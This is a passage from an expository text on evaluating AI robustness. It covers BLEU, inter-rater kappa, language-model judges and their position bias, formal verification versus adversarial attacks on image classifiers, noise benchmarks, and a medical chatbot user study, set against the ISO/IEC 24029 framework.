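Machine translation has relied on such tests for decades. The Russian edition of ISO/IEC's 2021 report, *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021* (2022), lists three works on them in its bibliography: Van Slype's 1979 study for the European Commission on evaluation methods, the 2002 paper that introduced the automatic score BLEU, and a 2014 paper by Graham and Baldwin on how to compare such scores.

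Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a translation program copes with typing errors in patients' messages. It could proceed as follows.

1. Draw a sample of messages and make a misspelt copy of each.
2. Run both versions through the program.
3. Give the translations to bilingual raters in random order, each with the correctly spelt original. If the raters saw the typing errors, they would know which translations to be suspicious of.
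4. Have each rater decide alone, by written instructions, whether the translation keeps the meaning.
5. Compare the two acceptance rates with a threshold that the hospital set beforehand.

The sample should not depend on anybody's taste. *Methodology for the Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* samples 2% of a document by taking every 50th sentence, with a minimum of three. An evaluator who follows this rule can't pick the easy sentences. But a document of 500 sentences yields only ten, too few to distinguish a program that gets 90% of sentences right from one that gets 70% right.

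Raters are slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for software to replace them. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU, which compares a translation with one or more reference translations written by people. It calculates what share of the translation's single words also appear in a reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares $p_1$ to $p_4$:

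$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right) \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $c$ is the number of words in the translation and $r$ the number in the reference, so the first factor penalises translations that are too short. Take the reference "The doctor will call you tomorrow morning" and two invented translations:

| Translation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
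| The physician will phone you tomorrow morning | 5/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| The doctor will not call you tomorrow morning | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.5 |

Any competent rater would rank the correct translation above the one that gives the patient the opposite of the truth. But the correct translation scores zero, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, while the false one scores 0.5.

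This is a harsh test of BLEU, which pools its counts over a whole set of sentences, so a few synonyms that don't match the reference matter less. More references also help, and the first translation would score 1 if it were one of them. But BLEU measures overlap in wording, so a translation can score well even if one small wrong word reverses its meaning.

*Methodology for the Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* calls programs such as BLEU "more objective" than people. They are more reproducible, since anyone with the same reference gets the same score. But people wrote the reference, and researchers still judge an automatic score by how closely it follows human ratings. Graham and Baldwin (2014) devised a significance test for that comparison. For many of the newer scores they examined, they found too little evidence that the score followed human judgement better than BLEU did.

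### How much two judges agree

If one rater accepts a translation and another rejects it, at least one of the verdicts says more about the rater than about the translation. Testers therefore have several people rate the same outputs and measure how often they agree. Suppose two judges rate 100 translations:

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A accepts** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
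| **Judge A rejects** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 86 of the 100, which sounds good. But both accept nearly everything, so they would often agree even if neither had read the translations. If A accepted 88% at random and B accepted 86% at random, they would agree on 0.88 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.14, or 77.4%, of them. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.860 - 0.774}{1 - 0.774} = 0.38$$

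where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *DeepSurvey* (2026), in which experts compared literature surveys written by AI systems, gives a sense of the scale. Two experts had an average kappa of 0.70, while an expert and a rater who answered at random had one of −0.002.

The low kappa in the example reflects a real problem, because a hospital looking for dangerous translations would get quite different lists from the two judges. Of the 20 translations that at least one judge rejected, both rejected only 6. The kappa of 0.38 is also imprecise, since with 100 translations its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

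Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. Suppose two judges each give the right verdict on 90% of translations, whether good or bad, and make their mistakes independently. They then agree on 82% of any set. If half of the translations are good, kappa is 0.64. If 95% are good, kappa drops to 0.25, although the judges are just as competent. A good translation program produces few bad outputs, so its judges will tend to have a low kappa. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, shows the opposite case. A model and human raters agreed on 86.7% of verdicts, almost the same as in the table, but kappa was 0.71. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about 54%, so the verdicts must have been much more evenly divided.

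Researchers often describe these numbers with labels, usually from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. The labels are conventions, and not everyone uses the same ones. *AppellateGen* (2026), on AI-written court judgments, calls a kappa of 0.452 "substantial", while *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) calls 0.48 "moderate". The full table of verdicts is more informative than either label.

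Random rating errors also shrink the measured drop in performance, which makes a system look more robust than it is. The judges in the earlier example are right 90% of the time. If typing errors reduce the share of good translations from 95% to 75%, these judges will accept 86% of the translations of clean messages and 70% of the translations of messages with typing errors. The measured drop is 16 points, while the real one is 20, so the program would pass a test that allows a drop of up to 18 points when it should fail.

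Some raters are also stricter than others. If the acceptance rates of different raters on the same translations have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three raters has a standard error of about 2.9 points, however many translations they read. The hospital can reduce this error only by recruiting more raters. Strictness matters less when the hospital compares clean and misspelt messages, because each rater judges both kinds and a strict rater marks both down.

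### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model to rate outputs. It can rate thousands overnight, including free text for which a score such as BLEU would be useless. To check its ratings, they compare them with people's ratings of a sample of the same outputs.

The work on user simulations is a typical case. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge the results of software that imitates users of a digital product and recommends improvements. GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 43% when measured against the majority of human raters. When the researchers added one sentence telling it to be conservative, its kappa with the human majority rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 gave a kappa of 0.59. The results of an evaluation that uses a model judge therefore depend on the judge's exact instructions and model version, and the test protocol should include both.

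The human experts in that study reached an average kappa of 0.72 with each other. The researchers treat this as the ceiling for any judge, and GPT-5.4 reached two thirds of it. It is not a strict ceiling, because a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of reports written by automated research systems, with five experts per pair. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. If each expert independently picks the better report with a probability of 70%, two of them agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and a judge that is always right agrees with any one of them in 70%. On those assumptions, the model's result was close to the best possible. But it judged only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for its 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

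The result also depends on which humans the model has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which a model's agreement with medical experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, a model agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert gets easier as the experts disagree more, which inflates the first figure.

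An average over several criteria can hide a similar problem. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than the best single model's 0.75. For individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". Calling the whole test "subjective" or "objective" would miss that judging whether a reply embellishes what the user said requires interpretation, while whether it refers the user to professional help is close to a matter of fact.

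The largest comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covered 21 models and about 541,000 judgments. One of its three test sets, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers, each with a verdict from human experts. The models agreed with the experts in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well a model can judge.

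Chance cannot explain all of that gap. They report that the three possible verdicts on MT-Bench (first answer better, second answer better, tie) are about equally common. If so, chance agreement is one third whatever the model does, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%, not 85%. The figures probably differ because the raw one leaves out every comparison the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The models may therefore be fairly good at picking the better answer but poor at recognising when two answers are equally good.

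Norman and colleagues found that two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts whenever they rated the same items again, with a reliability above 0.95, but also favoured answers because of their position. The researchers showed every pair of answers in both orders, so a fair judge would choose the first position half of the time. Qwen's rate of choosing it was 19 percentage points away from half. Leaving ties aside, Qwen must have chosen the same position in both orders for at least 38% of pairs, reversing its verdict when the answers changed places. A laboratory that repeated the test would reproduce this bias.

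How well a model judges also depends on whether the questions have right answers. JudgeBench, another of the test sets, labels answers by correctness instead of human preference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench and 0.49 on MT-Bench. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did worse on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28 and it ranked twentieth, than on MT-Bench, where its kappa was 0.47 and it ranked fifth. A plausible explanation is that a strong model can work out the correct answer and a weaker one can't, while on questions of preference even a perfect judge could not match people who disagree with each other.

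### What the word "subjective" covers

ISO/IEC's 2021 report says that data from empirical methods are not necessarily reproducible "due to the inclusion of subjective assessment", and elsewhere describes these methods as relying on subjective observations. But it introduces its workflow for all three groups of methods as a way to assess robustness "using objective information", so it does not go as far as treating statistics and proofs as objective and trials and benchmarks as matters of opinion. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) restates the three groups without mentioning subjectivity, and describes empirical methods as those that assess a system in actual or simulated situations.

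The claim runs together three questions: who gives the verdict on each output, who designs the test, and whether a repeat would give the same result. The answers do not line up with ISO's three groups:

| Assessment | ISO group | What gives the verdict | What people choose | Would a repeat agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on labelled foggy images | Statistical | A script, using people's labels | Images, metric, threshold | Yes, with the same images and network |
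| Robustness proof | Formal | A verifier | Property, set of inputs | Yes, apart from time limits |
| Benchmark with a fixed answer key | Empirical | A script, using people's labels | Task, data, perturbations, scoring rule | Yes, with the same data and network |
| Field trial that counts crashes | Empirical | Events on the road | Place, period, comparison group | Only roughly, because traffic changes |
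| Panel that rates translations | Empirical | People | Sample, instructions, raters | Only roughly, because raters differ |
| Language model that rates translations | Empirical | A model | Prompt, model version, sample | Closely, while the version is available |

ISO's claim fits the panel of raters well, because experts disagree even with training and written criteria. The American readers of retinal photographs, for example, differed widely over which images they could grade. If a company's translation program narrowly passes with three raters, three others could fail it on the same outputs. Raters may also know what result their employer hopes for. The results of such a test need to include how far the raters agreed, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the verdict depends on which raters were chosen.

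Parts of many field trials have the same weakness. London police officers found some face-recognition matches credible, but identity checks confirmed fewer than a third of them, so an evaluation based on the officers' impressions would have been far too favourable.

But the identity checks in the same field trial established people's names, which are matters of fact rather than opinion. So are a collision between two cars and a tumour that doctors find a year after a clear mammogram. Waymo's crash comparison and the Swedish screening trial, both empirical in ISO's sense, rest mainly on events of this kind. People still have to define the events, and the definition can matter a great deal, as it did when the University of Michigan and Epic counted sepsis differently. However, two competent people who agree on a definition and go through the same records should arrive at nearly the same count.

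Such trials are hard to repeat because conditions change. The crowd in Soho would be different the next day even if machines replaced every police officer. ISO/IEC is right that the results may not be reproducible, but wrong to attribute this to human subjectivity. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More raters and clearer instructions reduce disagreement between people, while changes in traffic or patients call for a longer trial, a control group and a confidence interval.

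In other cases, the tester wants to measure opinion itself. A company might ask customers whether its translations are still pleasant to read when the source text is full of slang. Each answer is subjective, but the share of customers who say yes is a fact about them, and the company can estimate it from a random sample of customers, just as a tester can estimate an error rate from a sample of images.

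### Where benchmarks belong

Benchmarking is the clearest example of a method that doesn't fit its category. ISO/IEC classifies it as empirical but defines statistical methods as generating "reproducible measures of robustness based on specified datasets". ImageNet-C and RobustBench both fit the statistical definition, since a script scores the answers and no expert looks at them.

The 2025 draft on statistical methods weakens one possible defence of ISO's choice, which is that benchmarks lack thresholds. The report says that a robustness property assessed by statistical methods consists of one or more thresholds on a set of metrics, and a leaderboard has none. But the draft includes two techniques that it says assessors should use only to compare networks, one based on how far apart a network's classes lie and the other on the curvature of its output space. If a method can be statistical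 without an absolute pass mark, the lack of one does not make benchmarks empirical.

A better defence is that some benchmarks do depend on human verdicts. Translation contests have used panels of raters, and MT-Bench compares model judges with expert preferences. Such benchmarks include subjective assessment in the ordinary sense. Classifying each benchmark by how it produces its verdicts would make more sense than grouping them all together.

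### Judgement in statistics and proofs

Dataset labels are also human judgements. Somebody decided what each ImageNet photograph showed, sometimes wrongly, and a panel of specialists did the same for the retinal photographs in Thailand. A test on labelled data can be repeated exactly because every run uses the same recorded judgements. Other people would have labelled some items differently, and recording the labels does not make them more accurate.

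Choosing the data requires judgement too. The 2021 report says that there is no general method for assessing whether a dataset is relevant and that the choice "often relies on human judgment". The 2025 draft explains why this matters: in a statistical assessment nobody defines the perturbation formally, and the data capture it only implicitly. In the stop-sign test, "fog" means whatever is in the folder of foggy photographs. If the engineers collected them on mornings when the fog was thin enough to drive comfortably, they have made the test easier, perhaps without noticing. (The draft also remarks on the subjective interpretation of one property that it covers.)

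Formal methods need a detailed specification before they can be applied. Someone has to decide, for example, whether each pixel may change by 3 levels or 5, or whether white haze is a fair description of fog. The verifier can then prove that the system meets the specification, but mathematics cannot show that the specification was the right one. Even an objective proof therefore depends on a judgement about roads and weather.

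It is tempting to conclude that all three approaches are equally subjective. That doesn't follow either, because it matters when people exercise their judgement.

### Judgement before the test and during it

A rater who decides, output by output, whether a translation is "good enough" can adjust the standard to the results, perhaps without meaning to. An engineer who sets the limit at 10% before the test avoids this. Judgements fixed in advance are also much easier to challenge than a rater's impressions, because a critic can read the specification, object that the fog is too thin, and run the test again with thicker fog.

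*NOEMA* (2026) shows how strict this can be. It compares a small neural network for radio receivers with four other methods. Before generating any final results, the developers fixed the methods, 20 new random seeds, seven levels of signal quality, the main competitor, the performance measure, the confidence interval and the criterion for success. They had also already chosen the network. People made these choices, and others could dispute them, but nobody could have based them on which method won.

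Norman and colleagues wrote down seven hypotheses before they tested the newest models. One was that three reasoning models would all have a position bias below 0.05. Only one did, at 0.038; the others had 0.083 and 0.094. If they had chosen the limit after seeing the results, they could have picked 0.10 and reported that all three passed.

This answers the charge that a chosen threshold is as subjective as a rater's opinion. It is also the best argument for ISO's distinction, though it draws the line in a different place, between tests that people fully specified in advance and tests that require further decisions along the way. Proofs and benchmarks with fixed scoring rules belong to the first group. The Swedish mammography trial very nearly does too, because its researchers chose their outcome and their limit before it began. Panels of raters belong to the second group, as does any "statistical"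 test whose metric people choose after seeing the numbers.

A test fixed in advance can still be a bad one. A carmaker can specify thin fog, generous thresholds and a convenient metric months before the first image, then follow the protocol exactly. Judgement during the test can also help. It is most useful for failures that nobody thought of beforehand, because a fixed scoring rule counts only what its designers foresaw. A rater who reads "The doctor will not call you" will notice a failure that BLEU's designers did not build into the score. The observers in the Thai clinics likewise noticed that rejected photographs caused harm, which the accuracy figures had left out.

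Testers can make part of the judgement before they see the outputs. Written criteria help, since a rater who has to answer "Does the translation change who does what, or when?" has less to decide than one who has to answer "Is it good?" Using a language model with a fixed version and prompt as the judge leaves almost nothing to decide afterwards. But a fixed judge also repeats its mistakes, as Qwen's preference for one position shows. Measurement researchers distinguish reliability, meaning that an instrument gives the same reading again, from validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. ISO's concern about subjective assessment is mainly about reliability. Whether the results of a robustness test apply to real fog is a question of validity, and it arises for all three approaches.

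Statisticians have had a similar argument about their own methods for decades. In *Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2017) propose that statisticians stop using the words "objective" and "subjective". They would replace objectivity with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of how the answer depends on context. They add stability as a further virtue.

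Those questions are easier to apply to a robustness test than the word "subjective". Suppose the hospital publishes its instructions and all the verdicts, hides from the raters which messages had typing errors, and reports a kappa with its interval. Its test is transparent and reasonably impartial, and other hospitals can check whether they agree with it, even though every verdict is an opinion. Now suppose a supplier runs a script on secret photographs of foggy scenes and announces a false negative rate of 8%. The supplier can reproduce that figure exactly, but a buyer cannot check whether the photographs look like any road the car will drive on.

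## The three approaches applied to the same systems

Two assessors can test the same network, follow their protocols correctly and still reach opposite verdicts. The two-unit network we verified by hand is small enough to show how this happens.

### One small network, four results

The network computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Suppose each input may vary by up to 0.3 from 0.5, and $y$ must stay above 0. The permitted inputs form a square with sides of 0.6.

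A verifier reports that the network is not robust, because $y$ is −0.2 at the corner (0.8, 0.2).

Random sampling measures how common such failures are. The output is zero or negative only where $x_2 \le x_1/3$. Within the square, this condition holds in a small triangle in one corner, where $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and $x_1/3$. The triangle is $\tfrac{1}{5}$ wide and $\tfrac{1}{15}$ high, so its share of the square is

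$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac15 \times \tfrac1{15}}{0.6^2} = \frac{1}{54} \approx 1.85\%$$

A tester who draws inputs uniformly at random from the square will find one failure per 54 inputs on average. If she draws only 100, the chance of seeing no failures is $(53/54)^{100}$, or about 15%. In that case she could properly conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. This would still be true, since the actual rate is about 1.9%.

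A gradient attack that starts at the centre misses the failure, because $x_1 - x_2$ is exactly 0 there and common software treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as zero. The attack therefore lowers both inputs equally and ends at (0.2, 0.2), where $y$ is 0.4. The same attack reaches (0.8, 0.2) and succeeds from any starting point in the half of the square where $x_1 > x_2$. An attack with ten random starts would miss the failure about once in 1,000 runs.

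In a field trial, the inputs come from actual use. Suppose they are sensor readings that always stay within 0.2 of 0.5. We have already proved that the network is robust for ε = 0.2, so it will not fail, however long the trial lasts.

These results are consistent. The proof determines whether any permitted input causes a failure, the sampling estimates what share of permitted inputs do, and the field trial tests the network on inputs that occur in practice. The network meets an acceptance threshold of failure on fewer than 5% of permitted inputs, but not one of no failures. The field result is relevant for a well-behaved sensor, but not for an input that somebody can manipulate, since an attacker will look for the inputs that cause failures.

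Proof and sampling are closely related here because we calculated the failure rate exactly from the network's formula. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) calls this the violation rate and notes that its complement is the probability that a random perturbation leaves the answer unchanged. For networks too large to verify, testers can only estimate the rate by plain sampling or multilevel splitting.

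### Exact robustness between two bounds

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) makes a similar comparison on networks that classify handwritten digits. For some networks, the complete verifier determined whether each test image had an adversarial example, which gave the exact robust accuracy. The paper compares this with the result of a PGD attack and with the accuracy that earlier, looser proofs could guarantee.

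The four measures of accuracy always come in the same order:

$$\text{proved} \;\le\; \text{exact} \;\le\; \text{under attack} \;\le\; \text{ordinary}$$

As in the RobustBench example, a valid proof can only understate the exact robust accuracy, and an attack can only overstate it. Ordinary accuracy is the highest because an image that the network already misclassifies counts as an error in all four measures.

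These are some of the results, converted from error rates to accuracies. The limit is the largest permitted change to a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Limit | Ordinary | Under PGD | Exact | Earlier proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% |
| Small convolutional | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
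| Large convolutional | 0.3 | 88.84% | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 58.02% |
| Small convolutional | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

In the top row, the attack missed a counterexample for 27 of the 10,000 test images, and the earlier proof failed to certify 144 images that were robust. Both gaps grow with the limit, and at a limit of 0.4 the attack overstates the network's robustness by almost 10 percentage points while the earlier proof understates it by more than 13.

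The choice of measure can also change which network looks better. At a limit of 0.3, the large convolutional network is more robust than the small one by about 1.6 points. The attack ranks them correctly but overstates the difference. The earlier proof puts the small network ahead by 7 points, so a buyer who compared those certified accuracies would have chosen the less robust network. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and how well the proof method suits it.

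Attacks can mislead in the same way. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that a ranking by accuracy under attack may not match the ranking by true adversarial robustness. Tjeng and colleagues could not determine which of two networks was more robust. Both had the same small convolutional design, and their accuracies under PGD were within 0.01 points of each other at a perturbation limit of 0.1. The first network's exact accuracy was 95.62%. The second had been trained on attacked images, and the solver reached its time limit of 1,200 seconds on some of the test images. Its exact accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 92.79% to 95.79%, which is between almost 3 points below the first network's and slightly above it.

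Finding exact answers took far more computation than running an attack. Checking all the test images for one of the easier networks took about ten hours on eight processors. Checking the network trained on attacked images took an average of 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 seconds for the other network of the same design.

Proved accuracies have since risen, largely through training that makes networks easier to verify. For digits at a limit of 0.3, *CTBENCH* (2024) reports a proved accuracy of 93.8%, above the exact 74% to 76% in the table. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, proved accuracy has risen less, from at most 22.7% for Tjeng and colleagues' network to 34.9%.

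### Random noise and worst-case attacks

A network can do well on random perturbations and fail completely under attack. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks with 13 methods on seven image datasets and measured their robustness to both. Their noise score is the probability that an image the network classifies correctly is still classified correctly after a random change to each pixel value.

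The table shows five versions of one network design on CIFAR-10. The last two columns multiply ordinary accuracy by the noise score, which gives roughly the share of *all* images that the network gets right in noise. (The calculation ignores the few wrong answers that noise happens to correct.)

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Noise score, changes up to 0.03 | All images right, up to 0.03 | All images right, up to 0.12 |
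|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| PGD attacks | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| CLP, a variant of adversarial training | 81.47% | 49.05% | 99.53% | 81.1% | 77.0% |
| AT-PR, which uses attacks to improve the noise score | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

Training on random noise raises the noise score to 99% but gives no protection against AutoAttack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work. Adversarial training raises both the noise score and the AutoAttack score.

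The methods rank differently under noise than under attack. Among the seven that use attacks in training, the order is almost reversed. CLP ranks first under AutoAttack and sixth in light noise, while AT-PR ranks last under AutoAttack and first in light noise. However, their noise scores all lie within half a percentage point of each other, so their order in light noise matters little in practice.

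Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free", and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at noise alone. These conclusions depend on their noise score, which leaves out images that the network misclassified before noise was added. Adversarial training produces many more of those errors. If we count all images, the noise-trained network classifies about 93% correctly in light noise, and the network trained on PGD attacks about 84%. The PGD-trained network does better only in heavy noise, with 80% against 66%. A camera maker who expects a little sensor noise and no attackers should therefore not choose adversarial training based on the noise score.

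A rough calculation shows why noise and attacks can have such different effects. Suppose the score for the correct answer depends equally strongly on each of $n$ input values, so that changing any one of them by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises or lowers the score by $w\varepsilon$. An attacker who changes every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction lowers the score by $nw\varepsilon$. Random changes between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ mostly cancel out, and their combined effect has a standard deviation of $w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. For a CIFAR photograph, which has 3,072 input values, the attack lowers the score by $3072\,w\varepsilon$, while noise typically changes it by $32\,w\varepsilon$, which is 96 times smaller. Real networks are not this simple, but the more inputs a network has, the less a random noise test can reveal about the worst case.

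Tolerating even a tiny failure rate can change whether a network is judged robust. For about 90% of the images that the standard network classifies correctly, less than about 1% of the noise patterns cause an error, but AutoAttack found a change that causes an error for almost every image.

The noise score also depends on the type of noise. At the heaviest setting, the standard network scores 47% under uniform noise and 31% under Gaussian noise. Testers rarely know the true distribution of perturbations, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) estimates risk conservatively for this case.

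### Attacks and bad weather

Fog and blur change many pixels in a coordinated way, unlike random pixel noise, but they do not target a particular network's weaknesses as attacks do. Of Croce and colleagues' four networks, the undefended one did best in heavy fog, but four networks are too few to show a general pattern. Larger comparisons from 2025 suggest that resistance to attack is a poor predictor of resistance to such corruptions.

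*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation networks, which label every pixel in a scene, under attacks and under corruptions such as fog. Among the segmentation networks, robustness to attacks correlated positively but not strongly with robustness to corruptions, and only when the attack was limited by the overall size of its change to the image. When the attack could change every pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels, almost all of the networks failed completely and so could not be ranked.

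Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. For each network, they divided accuracy under attack and accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C by ordinary accuracy. They found no statistically significant correlation between the two ratios across all the networks. The correlation was positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks, except those trained on a larger set of photographs. Earlier studies had found a link between the two kinds of robustness. When Hesse and colleagues repeated comparisons from earlier work with similar sets of networks, they reproduced most of the findings. Whether the two kinds of robustness are correlated therefore depends on which networks a study includes.

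AutoAttack reduced nearly all the ordinary networks to an accuracy below 0.1, so Hesse and colleagues used weaker attacks to tell them apart. This makes the lack of correlation less certain, because differences between networks under a weak attack may not reflect differences in the worst case. However, the main conclusions about training methods were similar with AutoAttack.

The other feature concerns three newer training recipes, applied to 19 network designs. With the longest recipe, the networks kept 47% of their accuracy under attack, compared with 12% after standard training. On ImageNet-C, they kept only 6%, compared with 50% after standard training. The 6% figure may reflect an error in the evaluation, since even AlexNet, from 2012, keeps 38%. The recipes account for up to 57 of the 326 networks, enough to hide a positive correlation among the rest.

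A manufacturer who cares about both fog and attackers has to test for both. However, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports that artificial corruptions can stand in for real changes in conditions, so a good result in simulated fog is some evidence that a system will do well in real fog.

### Medical chatbots with and without users

Benchmark results can be a much worse guide when a system's performance depends on the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested the same language models alone, on exam questions, with simulated users and with real users. The study, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026, is the source of the Science News figures on chatbots in the laboratory and in use.

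Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

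| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models with simulated users | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Models with real users | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group was better than the people with chatbots at naming a relevant condition (1.76 times the odds) and about as good at choosing what to do. Access to a model that could name a relevant condition 95% of the time did not help these participants.

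Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a shorter list is less likely to contain at least one relevant condition.

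Some of the failures were robustness failures in the narrow sense. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The usual substitutes for a trial with real users did not predict these results. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated users, played by another language model, were more successful than real users and varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none. Their success at naming conditions had no detectable relationship with that of real users.

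The study is limited because its participants only imagined being ill, without the pain or fear, and its models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The 94.9% is still the correct figure for a model that receives a complete description of the case, and it would be relevant to software that reads a doctor's notes. As in the Thai eye clinics, much of the loss in performance arose in the interaction between the system and the people around it, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

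### The approaches side by side

The table separates attack-based benchmarks from field trials, although ISO/IEC classes both as empirical, because they cover different inputs and fail in different ways.

| | Statistical test on a sample | Formal proof | Attack-based benchmark | Field trial or user study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | How often does the system fail on inputs of this kind? | Does any permitted input make it fail? | Can these attacks make it fail, and which system resists them best? | How well does it work for the people who use it? |
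| **Inputs covered** | The sample and, by inference, the distribution it came from | Every input in a mathematically defined set | The inputs that the search tries | The situations that arise during the trial |
| **Guarantee** | A confidence limit on the failure rate | Certainty for the whole set | Any failure found is real; a failed search guarantees nothing | A confidence interval for similar conditions |
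| **Assumptions** | Independent inputs from the right distribution; correct labels | A sound verifier; a realistic specification; a deployed network that computes what the verifier analysed | Attacks that suit the defence; no tuning to the test | Later users, places and software versions like those in the trial; a way to discover missed failures |
| **Cost** | About $3/p$ failure-free tests to rule out a failure rate of $p$ | Seconds to hours per input; out of reach for the largest models | Many runs of the network per input, plus expert work on new attacks | Often months or years, and sometimes risk to the public |
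| **Typical wrong conclusion** | "It passed 100 random tests, so no input can make it fail." | "The verifier found no proof, so the network is not robust." | "It survived the attack, so it is robust." | "Nothing went wrong in the trial, so nothing will." |

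## How the ISO/IEC 24029 series treats the three approaches

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, a 2021 report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical approaches. Part 2, a 2023 standard, covers formal methods, and Part 3, a 2025 draft, covers statistical methods. The same subcommittee prepared all three, but they place different obligations on an assessor and are not always consistent with each other.

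### A report, a standard and a draft

ISO documents use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities. A company must meet a standard's requirements to claim conformity with it, but need not follow its recommendations.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All three approaches | Formal methods | Statistical methods |
| Type of document | Technical report | International standard | Draft international standard |
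| Date | March 2021 | August 2023 | December 2025 |
| Purpose | Background on existing methods | How to select, apply and manage formal methods | How to assess robustness with statistical methods |
| Contains requirements | No | Yes | Yes, once published |

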